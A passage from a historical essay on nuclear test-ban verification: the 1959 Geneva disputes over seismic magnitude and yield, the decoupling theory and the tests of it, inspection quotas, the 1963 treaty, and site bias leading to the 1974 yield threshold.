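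The slope was also in dispute. A slope of 1 means that wave amplitude rises in proportion to yield, while a slope of ⅔ means that eight times the yield gives only four times the amplitude. The American physicists Latter, Martinelli and Teller (1959) showed in *A seismic scaling law for underground explosions* that the slope is 1 if every explosion damages the surrounding rock in a similar pattern and the rock beyond transmits only low-frequency waves. But the theory came after the observations it explained, and a handful of small explosions was not enough to determine the slope. Seismologists are still refitting it. The conference abstract *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) proposes a slope of 1 for the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where a 1992 study had found 0.75.

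The United States seems to have used the other American relation in the table, m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y, both before and after the working group. Richards and Zavales think Romney's testimony to Congress relied on it, although they take the formula from a paper he gave in October 1960. The magnitudes American scientists calculated for the January 1959 paper support this view. For Rainier, Logan and Blanca (at 19 kt), the formula gives 4.05, 4.37 and 4.75, close to the reported 4.06, 4.4 and 4.8. The jump from 5 to 20 kt also requires a slope of about ⅔, since a slope of 1 would have given only 12 or 13 kt.

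Romney's paper of October 1959 and the American case in Geneva used M = 3.65 + log Y. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which it equated with 19 or 20 kt. That matches the older formula, but the one the Americans had defended in Geneva two months earlier gives about 13 kt. The reason for the switch is unclear. The two formulas may not describe quite the same quantity, because the 1960 proposal used the "unified" magnitude scale and Riznichenko had accused the Americans of using the local one. They almost agree at 5 kt and differ by a quarter of a magnitude unit at 1 kt.

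### 25,000 earthquakes or 3,000

The lines mattered because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. The lower the magnitude of a 1 kt explosion, the more earthquakes a monitor has to distinguish it from. The experts in 1958 had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were larger than a 1 kt explosion. The Americans raised this estimate to 25,000, while the Soviets lowered it to 7,400 and then, in their final report, to 3,000.

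The two final figures differ by a factor of about eight. How much of that comes from the curves depends on how quickly earthquakes become more numerous as magnitude falls. American estimates from the period put the yearly number of shallow Soviet earthquakes at 100 above magnitude 4.75 and 600 above 4.0, or about eleven times as many for each unit of magnitude. Better counts a few years later gave 40 and 170, or about seven times as many. At those rates, the gap of 0.55 units at 1 kt multiplies the number of earthquakes by between 2.9 and 3.7. The curves would then explain less than half of the eightfold difference as a simple ratio, or between a half and three-fifths on a logarithmic scale. The American figure is 3.4 times the first Soviet figure of 7,400, which is about the difference the curves alone would produce. The cut to 3,000 must have come from something else, such as the magnitude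 scale or the count of earthquakes.

This estimate assumes that both sides began with the same number of earthquakes at each magnitude, and that Soviet earthquakes become rarer with increasing magnitude at the same rate as earthquakes worldwide. It also assumes that the Americans calculated 25,000 from the curve they were defending in Geneva, which is doubtful. Romney had told Congress that 20,000 earthquakes a year reached magnitude 4. If earthquakes become ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, about 25,000 a year exceed 3.9, the magnitude of a 1 kt explosion on the older American formula, and about 45,000 exceed 3.65. If the Americans took their count from the older formula, the curves explain only a twofold difference between the two sides' counts.

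Some Americans came to think the quarrel over the earthquake count was overblown. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist in the delegation, told Congress in April 1960 that good records of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. Any figure for the world or the Soviet Union was therefore an extrapolation, and its uncertainty was considerably larger than the change Hardtack II had made. Many American scientists concluded that the number of inspections was essentially a political question, as Moscow had been saying, but they still thought the evidence on first motion was important.

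### Whether either side argued in bad faith

The American scientists had expected shared data to produce agreement. Frank Press told the Soviets that scientists with the same data ought to reach similar conclusions, and that the two sides had failed to do so because they were communicating badly. He and his colleagues pressed for small informal meetings. The Soviets agreed to these only in the final week, and they narrowed some differences but left the main ones. Better communication could not have settled whether to keep a reading from the shadow zone, because each side already understood the other's procedure.

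The working group ended in December without a joint conclusion. Its report had four annexes. One listed agreed improvements to the network, and the other three gave the separate views of the Soviet, British and American delegations. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) blamed "politically guided Soviet experts" and called their annex "technically unsupportable". The Soviets accused the Americans of using one-sided material to undermine confidence in the control system.

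The political commentator Robert Gilpin took the American side in 1962, writing that the Soviets had first tried to discredit the data with "specious scientific arguments" and had turned to contrived technicalities when that failed. Barth, who read the verbatim records, found no evidence that the Soviet scientists doubted their arguments were at least scientifically justifiable. He also found that the American instructions did not tell the delegates to stress disagreement. But the scientists divided entirely by nationality on technical questions, even though the Americans ranged from firm supporters of a test ban to declared opponents.

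A delegate who doubted his own case is unlikely to have said so on the record, so the absence of such doubts from the transcripts doesn't prove much. Jacobson and Stein infer from the Soviet delegates' behaviour that they had orders not to accept anything that made the 1958 network look weaker, but a scientist with such orders can still believe his arguments. Gilpin thought the Soviet scientists were no more political than the Americans. Jacobson and Stein quote this judgement but insist that the two groups worked in different ways. The Americans supplied most of the measurements, and the Soviets, who had never set off a nuclear device underground, mostly criticised those measurements.

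The choices each side made are more informative than whether it was sincere. Riznichenko could defend leaving out the shadow zone, and Romney could defend keeping it in. But each of the Soviet choices described here raised the magnitude of small explosions, and the American choices kept it low. A delegation can get the answer its government prefers without inventing anything, by resolving each doubtful point in the same direction, and in 1959 there were many doubtful points.

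The chapter *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions* lists the disagreement over the magnitude-yield relation among the reasons the early talks on a comprehensive ban failed. The two sides also disagreed at the same meetings over whether a tester could muffle an explosion in a large cavity, which many of the American scientists considered the more serious problem.

### Project Vela and the worldwide network

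The dispute did produce better seismology. On 6 and 7 January 1959, just after Wadsworth had handed over the new data, a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner met in Washington to look for ways to improve the Geneva network. Its members included Bethe, Benioff, Press, Romney and Tukey. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* proposed, among other things, ten times as many seismometers at each post, small unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions, and new instruments for existing earthquake stations around the world, at American expense if necessary.

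The government took up much of this in Project Vela, a research programme that the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency began in 1959. Pure seismology in the United States had previously received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The Berkner panel proposed about $18 million a year for improvements, plus money for test explosions, and government spending on seismology roughly matched the panel's recommendation. The government carried out the planned chemical explosions but postponed the nuclear ones, because the Soviets wanted safeguards against their use for weapons work and the two sides could not agree on any.

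Vela also paid for the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network. The Advanced Research Projects Agency's *Project VELA Proceedings of Symposium, October 1960* covers the early plans for its layout and operation. The network grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States, all recording continuously in the same format. Before that, most recordings were on paper and rarely left the institution that had made them. The network's earthquake records became important evidence for the theory of plate tectonics. For the test ban talks, they gave seismologists a way to check Romney's figures.

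| | Romney's testimony, 1959 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, worldwide | About 20,000 | About 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude a Geneva-type network could reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5, even with fewer stations |
| Earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China indistinguishable from 5 kt explosions | 100 to 500 | About zero |

All these errors made a ban look harder to monitor than it was. Some came from poor records. American estimates of small Soviet earthquakes, for example, were extrapolated from the earthquakes of 1932 and 1936. By August 1962 the United States expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union, and it told the Soviets that it would accept fewer inspections.

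The last row in the table changed mostly because seismologists found a better way of identifying earthquakes. Earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions whose short-period waves are the same size. In a study published in 1963, surface waves from most earthquakes were five to ten times larger than the largest from such explosions. By 1971 researchers had shown that comparing the two kinds of waves worked below magnitude 4 in Nevada. Romney should perhaps have been more careful, since the Berkner panel had already proposed using surface waves in January 1959. But the panel conservatively guessed that they would identify only a quarter of the earthquakes that were as strong as a 5 kt explosion, which would still have left hundreds unidentified.

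The Americans were right about first motion, because the first movement of the ground often emerges so gradually from the noise that analysts cannot tell whether it went up or down. The Soviets correctly predicted that a ban would become easier to monitor, but they had defended that view with a test that seismologists soon found unreliable.

Both sides misjudged the number of earthquakes. The modern count of 7,500 a year above magnitude 4, combined with the 1981 relation for Nevada, suggests that about 9,000 earthquakes a year are larger than a 1 kt explosion there. This figure is rough because magnitudes measured in 1959 are not strictly comparable with later ones. The American estimate was nearly three times too high, and the final Soviet estimate was about three times too low. The closest estimate was the 10,000 that the experts had agreed on in 1958, when they had data only from Rainier.

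## Hidden explosions: the decoupling discovery

The 1959 dispute over magnitudes concerned explosions that nobody had tried to conceal. Both sides fitted their magnitude-yield relations to ordinary tests and applied them as though a government breaking a treaty would test the same way, when it could try to make its explosions look smaller. Early in 1959, American physicists calculated that a tester could weaken the seismic signal of an underground explosion by a factor of several hundred. The experts of 1958 had barely discussed this kind of concealment, and Bethe had told them it could not be done.

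A compliance model that ignores the possibility of decoupling describes only honest testers. Including it is hard because someone has to decide how capable and determined the imagined cheat is. In the years that followed, people often conflated three claims that rest on very different evidence: that physics allows a tester to muffle an explosion, that a government could do it secretly at a useful size, and that a hidden test would matter militarily.

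### Why a cavity muffles an explosion

In an ordinary underground test, the device is tamped, meaning it sits tight against the rock. The explosion melts and crushes the nearby rock and permanently pushes the rock beyond it outward, which sends out strong seismic waves. If the device explodes in the middle of a large cavity instead, the energy spreads through the gas before it reaches the wall. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the wall stays below the rock's elastic limit, so the wall springs back and most of the energy remains in the cavity as hot, compressed gas. This weakening of the seismic signal is called decoupling. The decoupling factor is the signal of a tamped explosion divided by the signal of a decoupled one of the same yield.

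Once a cavity is large enough for its wall to respond elastically, enlarging it further does not weaken the distant signal. The gas pressure is proportional to the energy released divided by the cavity's volume, and the wall gives way by an amount proportional to that pressure multiplied by the same volume. The volume cancels, so the signal depends only on the energy, and a tester cannot eliminate it by digging a larger cavity.

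Decoupling adds a new term to the magnitude-yield relation:

m = A + B log₁₀ (Y ÷ D)

Here D is the decoupling factor, which is 1 for a tamped explosion. The monitor measures m and can hope to learn A and B from past tests, but the tester chooses D. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) put the magnitude of a tamped 1 kt explosion in Soviet salt, in a region that transmits seismic waves well, at 4.46. The same explosion, fully decoupled, would have a magnitude of 2.61, which corresponds to a D of about 70.

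### What the Berkner panel would vouch for

The theory came from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Barth traces it to a suggestion by Teller in 1958. One of its main developers was Albert Latter, whose brother Richard had helped calculate the network of 650 posts for the Geneva conference. Albert Latter opposed a test ban and had just written a book with Teller. He estimated that decoupling could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300 kt explosion would look like a 1 kt explosion.

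Lloyd Berkner's panel on improving the Geneva network, whose members included Latter and Bethe, took up the problem on 5 and 6 March 1959. Berkner sent the findings to James Killian, the president's science adviser, in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*. The panel's own calculation gave a decoupling factor of about 700 compared with the Rainier explosion of 1957. Taken at face value, this meant that a network able to detect 5 kt could miss a 3.5-megaton explosion.

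The panel was much more cautious in its formal conclusion. It said a tester could reduce the signal "by a factor of ten or more", and it based the factor of ten on two shots in the 1958 Hardtack II series, Evans and Tamalpais. Their yields were roughly equal, but the signal from Evans was ten times weaker even though nobody had tried to muffle it. The panel wanted experiments before anyone relied on a larger figure.

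The panel had good reasons. Its members did not know how much pressure rock could take before it deformed permanently. They called themselves "entirely ignorant" about how often cracks occur in rock, and a cracked wall would move much further and send out a correspondingly larger signal. They had not worked out what long-period surface waves a decoupled explosion would produce, which might reveal it. The theory also predicted a ground shock about 30 times weaker than the one measured from explosions of the same yield in the open air, a "paradox" that the panel wrote "should be cleared up."

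Size was another obstacle. If rock stays elastic at a pressure of 50 atmospheres, which the panel assumed without knowing, a 1 kt explosion needs a cavity with a radius of 33 metres. At a fixed pressure the volume grows in proportion to the yield, so the radius grows with its cube root:

| Yield | Cavity radius | Volume to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kt | 33 m | 150,000 m³, about 60 Olympic swimming pools |
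| 10 kt | 71 m | 1.5 million m³ |
| 100 kt | 153 m | 15 million m³, about six Great Pyramids |
| 3,500 kt | about 500 m | 525 million m³, about 200 Great Pyramids |

Decoupling was hardest to carry out at the high yields where it would, in theory, have been most useful. The cavity's radius grows slowly with yield, but the tester has to excavate its volume, which grows much faster. The panel roughly estimated the cost at a million dollars per kiloton, and it admitted that size and cost would make the method very difficult to use for the largest explosions. The National Academies point out that a larger cavity is also more likely to collapse before the test and must lie deeper to hold in the gas.

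### Bethe and Latter in Geneva

The Soviet government was outraged. It asked why a country that was serious about an agreement would spend time and money on ways to evade it. When the scientists met in Geneva in November 1959, Fedorov at first refused to discuss the theory.

Bethe and Latter presented the decoupling theory together, though they disagreed about a test ban. Bethe's involvement is good evidence that the theory was more than a tactic, since he wanted a ban and had to abandon his own claim from the year before. Richards and Zavales quote his later remark that "the Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole." He thought they were shocked at the implication that they would cheat on such a scale.

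The Soviet experts then attacked the theory's account of how the gas and the shock would behave. The seismologist Konstantin Goubkin concluded that a large cavity would have essentially no effect on the signal. Mikhail Sadovsky suggested that it might even make the signal stronger. Fedorov, who knew Latter's published views on testing, asked Fisk why Latter had come: "To help us finish with the testing of weapons or to prevent that?"

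Historians differ slightly on how the argument ended. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviets admitted after several meetings that the theory was valid but said that nobody had shown it would work in practice. Barth reports that they dismissed it as speculation and an act of faith. The two accounts are compatible if the Soviets accepted the mathematics but doubted that real rock would behave that way. Most of the evidence at the time was theoretical, though British tests that summer with small TNT charges in cavities seemed to support the theory. The meeting ended without a recommendation for countering the technique.

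The Soviet complaint about motives had some merit. A physicist can invent a way of cheating in a few weeks, but testing it takes years, and until then opponents of a treaty can quote the most alarming version of the theory. But motives don't affect how rock behaves, and the Soviet delegation offered no better estimate of D. Under its position, the monitor would have had to assume that D was always 1.

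### The Cowboy tests

The United States soon tested the idea with conventional explosives in the Cowboy series. Latter (1960) presented the results at a conference in March 1960, in *Concealment of Underground Explosions*. The experimenters used two spherical cavities in salt, 12 and 30 feet across (3.7 and 9.1 metres), and charges of 20 to 2,000 pounds (9 to 900 kg). They compared the signals with those from tamped charges of the same size in the same salt.

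Where the cavity was large enough to keep the wall elastic, the tamped charge gave a signal about 120 times larger than the charge in the cavity, which strongly supported the decoupling principle. Latter still kept 300 as his best estimate because the Geneva network's performance had been worked out for explosions in Nevada tuff, a soft volcanic rock. He argued that a tamped explosion in salt gave a signal two or three times weaker than one in tuff, so the combined factor was about 300.

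That argument soon failed, when the United States fired Gnome, a tamped 3 kt device, in New Mexico salt in December 1961. Scientists had expected from the Cowboy results that the signal would be about two and a half times weaker than the same explosion would give in tuff. Instead, Gnome's signals were significantly larger than those of Logan, a 5 kt explosion in tuff. Without the extra factor for salt, the measured decoupling factor was 120, and it came from charges of less than a ton.

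Cowboy also showed that decoupling still partly worked in a cavity that was too small, although theorists had supposed that it would fail completely if the wall deformed. When the experimenters put 1,000 pounds in the smaller cavity, the pressure was about 15 times too high, but the decoupling factor fell only from 120 to about 30. With 2,000 pounds, it fell to about half that. Latter concluded that a tester could explode 20 kt in a cavity meant for 1 or 2 kt, that cavities of this size already existed, and that the Geneva network would not detect the explosion. He also thought that a nuclear explosion in an undersized cavity would be decoupled at least as well as a chemical one. His 20 kt conclusion extrapolated from half a ton of explosive to 20,000 tons, and in the same short paper he listed it alongside the measured results as a consequence of the tests.

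### Salmon, Sterling and Azgir

Testing the theory with a nuclear explosion took much longer. The Defense Department planned six explosions, some tamped and some decoupled, under the name Project Dribble, then suspended the work for lack of money. In September 1962 it planned a cavity for a 100-ton shot, expecting construction to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction. Richards and Zavales take this as a sign of how hard decoupling is, even for a government that doesn't need to hide its work.

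The United States eventually tested decoupling in a cavity made by another explosion. It fired Salmon, a tamped 5.3 kt device, in a salt dome in Mississippi, and then in 1966 set off a 0.38 kt device called Sterling in the cavity Salmon had left. The decoupling factor was about 70, so the 380-ton explosion produced a seismic signal like that of a tamped explosion of about 5 tons. Computer calculations made just before the test had predicted a factor of about 125. Sterling is still the only nuclear explosion known to have been almost fully decoupled.

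The Soviet Union carried out a larger experiment in 1976 at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. It detonated an 8 to 10 kt device in a cavity about 74 metres across, left by a 64 kt explosion five years earlier. By the Berkner panel's cautious scaling, this cavity was big enough for only 1.4 kt, so the explosion was at most about seven times too large for it. The decoupling factor was only 12 to 15. Many stations in Europe and Asia recorded the test, as did some as far away as Canada, and news reports soon identified it as a decoupled nuclear explosion.

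| Explosion | Yield | Overload of the cavity | Decoupling factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowboy, in the best cases | under a ton, chemical | none | about 120 |
| Cowboy, 1,000 pounds | about half a ton, chemical | about 15 times | about 30 |
| Sterling, 1966 | 0.38 kt, nuclear | close to none | about 70 |
| Azgir, 1976 | 8 to 10 kt, nuclear | seven times at most | 12 to 15 |

Azgir is the best evidence on Latter's claim about 20 kt. Its cavity was less overloaded than Cowboy's smaller one, but it muffled the explosion less than half as well. At Azgir's decoupling factor, a 20 kt explosion would look like one of 1.3 to 1.7 kt. The 1958 experts expected their network to identify few explosions that small, so such a test might well have escaped identification, though by a narrower margin than Latter thought. Later computer models also overestimated decoupling. According to the National Academies,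 models adjusted to match Sterling gave a factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir, about four times too high. However, two nuclear explosions are very little data, and both were in salt. The only tests in hard rock have used chemical explosives, about ten tons at most, and gave factors of about 20 to 40.

### What a tester could hide

The principle of decoupling is not in doubt. But according to the National Academies, nobody could fully decouple a 70 kt test, and the modern network would detect 1 kt with confidence. They complain that people still cite Sterling as proof that a 70 kt test can be made to look like 1 kt and escape the treaty's monitors, a claim they call "doubly false".

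Estimates of the largest explosion a tester could hide have fallen steadily:

| Assessment | Largest explosion that a tester might hide |
|---|---|
| Berkner panel, 1959, theory alone | 3,500 kt |
| Latter, 1960 | 100 kt, or 20 kt in existing cavities |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1988 | 10 kt |
| National Academies, 2002 | 1 to 2 kt |
| National Academies, 2012 | about 1 kt, and a few hundred tons at well-monitored sites |

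These figures are not directly comparable, because the first assumes that any cavity is possible and the later ones assume much better seismometers than existed in 1959. For yields from 1–2 kt up to 10 kt, the Office of Technology Assessment thought the only plausible way to hide a test was in a large cavity in a salt dome. Few countries have suitable domes, and most of the Soviet ones are now in Kazakhstan. A tester could also reuse a cavity left by an earlier nuclear explosion, as the superpowers did, but that explosion would have to be 14 to 20 times larger than the hidden one. Monitors know where all the useful cavities of this kind are.

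Better instruments have also made decoupling less effective. It suppresses slow vibrations much more than fast ones. For a 10 kt explosion, calculations show that it weakens the signal by a factor of about 70 at low frequencies but only about 15 at ten cycles per second. Fast vibrations fade with distance, so the widely spaced posts of the Geneva network would have missed most of them, but modern stations within about 1,600 km can often record them. The Berkner panel anticipated this in 1959 and estimated that close stations would halve its decoupling factor of 700.

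Seismologists also give some credence to the idea of hiding a nuclear test among the blasts of a working mine. Mining companies split a large charge into small ones and fire them in rapid sequence, which breaks rock better and makes a weaker signal than a single explosion would. They do this even in the few blasts that use more than ten thousand tons of explosive. Seismologists can tell such a sequence from a single explosion, so a nuclear test has to be less than a tenth the size of the mine blast to stay hidden. That limits the method to tests of about 10 to 50 tons.

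A later claim of successful evasion also failed to hold up. According to a 1995 study, the Soviet Union conducted evasive tests in mines in 1972 and 1979, but 47 open stations had recorded the first explosion at magnitude 4.6, and a seismic array in Norway had recorded the second.

Monitors usually quote the yield that they would detect nine times out of ten. Someone planning a secret test wants a yield that the network would miss nine times out of ten, which is about a third as large. For tamped explosions in parts of Eurasia that transmit seismic waves well, the National Academies put the first figure at about 90 tons and the second at about 35 tons. If each test has a 90 percent chance of escaping notice and the risks are independent, the chance that all of them do is 81 percent for two tests, 73 percent for three and less than half for seven.

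Uncertainty about D is therefore a problem for both the monitor and the cheat. A cautious monitor in the 1960s had to allow for a factor of 100 or more, while a cautious cheat had to assume the smallest plausible factor, because he could not measure his own without setting off the explosion he wanted to hide. Participants in the 1959 debate considered only the monitor's problem.

### Whether a hidden test would matter

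How much harm a small secret test could do is mostly a military question. In 1962 a panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, estimated that the network the United States was proposing would detect explosions down to 1.5 to 3 kt in tuff and 10 to 20 kt in loose sediment. Below those yields, Nitze said, the Soviet Union could still study most of the important technical principles of nuclear weapons. His superior, Robert McNamara, nonetheless thought the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty than with one. The two judgements are compatible, because McNamara was comparing what the Soviet Union could learn by cheating, which was Nitze's concern, with what it could learn by testing freely.

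Half a century later, a National Academies committee reached a conclusion close to McNamara's. It found that Russia and China would probably need several tests of many kilotons to deploy new types of strategic weapon outside their experience, and that monitors would probably detect these tests despite attempts to hide them. Smaller hidden tests might help Russia modernise its weapons or develop low-yield ones for the battlefield, but the committee knew of no such benefit that would force the United States to resume testing. This is a fairly narrow standard of harm, because a government bordering Russia might care about new battlefield weapons even if Washington did not need to test in response. The committee acknowledged that such weapons could threaten American allies.

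### Inspection quotas and the 1963 treaty

On 13 April 1959, within a month of the Berkner report, Eisenhower stepped back from a complete ban and offered to ban only the tests that both sides could police, which meant those in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 km. Decoupling and the Hardtack data both contributed to the offer, but the record does not show which mattered more. Khrushchev rejected it, saying that all tests could be policed and that the Americans would go on testing underground and in space.

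The American proposal of February 1960 partly avoided the difficulty. It would have banned underground explosions above magnitude 4.75. A decoupled test with a smaller signal would not have broken the treaty, so nobody would have had to know D to enforce it. In exchange, the United States would have accepted that the Soviet Union might lawfully test devices of unknown size. The Soviet Union agreed to the threshold in March but wanted a moratorium on all tests below it, which brought back the problem of hidden tests.

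The same American proposal set a yearly quota of visits to the sites of unidentified events. This largely conceded Moscow's point that the number of inspections was a political matter, and the two sides then bargained over it:

| Date | American demand in the Soviet Union | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | about 20 a year | no figure |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
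| Late 1962 and early 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |

Burr and Montford find that Kennedy would have considered six or even five inspections if the two sides had agreed on how they would work. Early in 1963 the governments also discussed unmanned recording stations on Soviet soil, known as "black boxes". The Americans thought seven stations might be enough, and the Soviets would accept three.

The quota of 20 inspections was meant to sample 20 or 30 percent of unidentified events, depending on the account. By August 1962 the United States expected 10 to 15 events a year, so three inspections would have covered 20 to 30 percent of them, the same share it had wanted in 1960. But by then Washington had dropped the threshold and was proposing to ban all tests, so inspectors would also have had to deal with the much more numerous small events.

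Decoupling weakened the case for any inspection quota. Inspectors go where the network has recorded something suspicious, and a well-hidden test might not register at all. A partly hidden test would register as one of many small events, so more inspections would help, but no number would satisfy an opponent who believed decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 300. In January 1963 Teller told Republican congressmen that accepting the Soviet terms would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. In March, Romney told Congress that the factor could be 200. The largest factor anyone had measured was 120, with conventional explosives, and Sterling, a nuclear test of decoupling, was still three years away.

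Decoupling was only one reason for the failure to ban underground tests. Khrushchev had his own reasons for refusing inspectors, and wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing in every environment. Jacobson and Stein seriously doubt that the Senate would have ratified the comprehensive treaty that the United States proposed in 1962 and 1963, even if Moscow had accepted it. But decoupling gave opponents of a ban an argument that supporters could not rebut with better earthquake counts, at a time when those counts were making a ban look easier to monitor.

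On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, and for the first time he did not also ask for an underground moratorium. Averell Harriman, the American envoy, went to Moscow with instructions to try for a complete ban and settle for a partial one. Frank Press, the only seismologist in the delegation, hoped to talk to his Soviet counterparts, but the Americans heard that they were all away or unavailable. The negotiators gave up on the complete ban within days.

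The treaty they agreed on has no inspectors, quotas or control posts, and each government relies on its own instruments to check the other. The Joint Chiefs supported it on four conditions, including an extensive programme of underground tests. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

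## Site bias: why equal magnitudes meant unequal yields

The 1963 treaty set no limit on underground tests, although the United States and the Soviet Union had nearly agreed on one in 1960. That year the Soviet Union accepted the American threshold of magnitude 4.75 and agreed to joint research to lower it, but the two governments could not agree on smaller tests or inspections. When they returned to the idea in 1974, they limited yield instead of magnitude.

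A magnitude limit applies to something that distant stations can measure. The parties still need to agree on stations, a magnitude scale and distance corrections, which they had failed to do in 1959, but they don't need the constants that convert magnitude to yield in each other's rock. They can even disagree about what yield the limit allows. In 1960, American experts took magnitude 4.75 to mean about 20 kt, while the formula Soviet scientists had defended in Geneva a few months earlier gives about 7 kt, though that formula may have used a different magnitude scale.

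But what a weapon designer can learn from a test depends on its yield, and explosions of very different yields can produce the same magnitude. By the later relations that Richards and Zavales quote, magnitude 4.75 means about 10 kt in Nevada but only about 2.5 kt at Balapan, the part of the main Soviet test site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union later fired its largest tests under the 1974 treaty. A ban on tests above magnitude 4.75 would have allowed the United States to test devices about four times as large as the Soviet Union could test at Balapan. The systematic difference in magnitude between explosions of equal yield at two sites is called site bias.

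Neither government could have known the size of the bias in 1960, because the Soviet Union had never tested a nuclear device underground. On 3 March 1960, sixteen days before accepting the American figure, it fired 660 tons of TNT in an underground chamber in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan. The Soviets reported that the seismic waves were as strong as those from a 5 kt explosion "under Rainier conditions", meaning in Nevada rock. Such an explosion would release nearly eight times as much energy. Albert Latter, who had developed the decoupling theory, rejected the statement "because they have not given any confirmatory details". Richards and Zavales estimate that the Kirgizia explosion and a 5 kt explosion in Nevada would both have a magnitude of about 4.5, so the Soviet report was probably right. Part of the difference may come from comparing a chemical explosion with a nuclear one, but the report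 was an early hint that Soviet rock might make explosions look larger.

### Hot rock under Nevada

Site bias comes mainly from the upper mantle, the layer of hot rock below the Earth's crust. Under Nevada this layer is unusually hot, and the heat has stretched the crust above it. A P wave headed for a distant station travels steeply down through the layer, which absorbs much of the wave's energy. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) say in *The Politics of Verification* that the French test site in Algeria sits on similar rock. The Soviet sites in Kazakhstan and on Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic do not, and neither do the US test sites in Mississippi and Alaska.

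The United States had some warning of this bias from its own explosions. Gnome produced unexpectedly strong signals in 1961, but these could still be explained by the salt around the device. Longshot, an 80 kt explosion on an Alaskan island in 1965, was harder to dismiss. The formula based on Nevada tests gave a yield of 300 kt, 3.75 times too high. With a magnitude-yield slope of 0.81, that error corresponds to a bias of about 0.46 magnitude units.

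Seismologists could also estimate the bias at Soviet sites without knowing the yield of any Soviet test. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) describes several methods, two of which are largely independent of each other.

One uses Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface like ripples on a pond. The waves that seismologists measure for this purpose have a period of about 20 seconds, against one second for P waves. A wave loses a share of its energy in each cycle, so these slow waves lose much less on the way. Evernden and Marsh give a formula for explosions in hard rock anywhere:

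log₁₀ Y = 0.762 Mₛ − 1

Evernden and Marsh used Mₛ, the magnitude calculated from Rayleigh waves, to estimate the yields of 33 Soviet explosions. They compared these with the yields that the Nevada relation gives for the same explosions' P waves, which were three to four times higher. Explosions can release stress already stored in the surrounding rock, which distorts the surface waves, but Evernden and Marsh found no evidence that this had affected the results for the large Semipalatinsk tests.

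The other method uses travel times. Hot rock both slows and weakens P waves, so late arrivals suggest weak signals. For decades the Soviet Union had published the arrival times of earthquake waves at its standard stations, including one at Semipalatinsk, in ordinary seismological bulletins. Those times gave a bias of 0.45 units relative to Nevada, with a margin of only 0.02. Novaya Zemlya had no station close enough for the same calculation. The comparison with Rayleigh waves suggested a bias of about 0.35 there, so a single correction would not fit both Soviet sites.

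Some of the difference comes from the rock around the device, because an explosion in soft rock passes less of its energy into seismic waves. Sykes puts the bias at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units when the explosions are in the same type of rock, and at 0.4 to 0.5 in practice, because the United States fired most of its tests in softer rock than the Soviet Union did at Balapan.

Evernden says that he and John Filson demonstrated the bias in the early 1970s, and that the US government refused to accept it even though the Defense Department had sponsored the work and cleared it for publication. He was defending his own research, but Longshot had already shown an error of the same size, and van der Vink and Paine agree that the United States recognised the need for a correction in the mid-1960s.

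### From a magnitude limit to a yield limit

American officials were still thinking in magnitudes when the idea of a threshold came back in early 1974, as Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State and national security adviser, prepared for a trip to Moscow. In *Nuclear Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*, a memorandum from Kissinger's staff, Lodal defined a threshold ban as one on tests above "a specified seismic level" and warned that a government could break such a limit by accident because seismic signals are unpredictable. In a follow-up paper, *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*, Lodal and Sonnefeldt called the magnitude limit the standard version and worked through some examples.

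They estimated that magnitude 4.5 would allow 5 kt in hard rock and 50 kt in soft rock, so the limit would favour whichever side could test in softer ground. It would also encourage decoupling. At the top of the range, they thought magnitude 5.75 would allow about 140 kt in hard rock "such as at Semipalatinsk". The Balapan relation gives 54 kt, so their estimate was about two and a half times too high there, as one would expect if they had not allowed for the full site bias.

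The Pentagon had the same difficulty. In June 1974 a position paper by the DoD and AEC (1974), the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a limit of magnitude 5.8, with a quota of five larger tests a year for a limited period. It also insisted that any limit must apply equally to both countries. The published relations show what equal magnitudes would have meant:

| Magnitude limit | Largest test in Nevada | Largest test at Balapan |
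|---|---|---|
| 4.75, the American proposal of 1960 | about 10 kt | about 2.5 kt |
| 5.68 | 150 kt | about 44 kt |
| 5.8, proposed by the DoD and AEC | about 210 kt | about 63 kt |
| 6.08 | about 470 kt | 150 kt |

Any single magnitude limit would have allowed the two countries different yields. The treaty could have set a different limit for each site, but to choose those limits fairly, the negotiators would have needed the same knowledge of Soviet rock that a yield limit requires.

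The American position changed that same month. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, Kissinger (1974) told agencies that the United States could accept a yield threshold of at least 100 kt if the Soviets supplied "adequate geological information" and confined their weapon tests to specific sites. The memorandum does not explain the change, but the two conditions address the main weakness of a yield limit, which is that a monitor needs to know what rock the tester is using to estimate yield. That knowledge would be useless if the tester could move to unfamiliar ground.

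### Five weeks in Moscow

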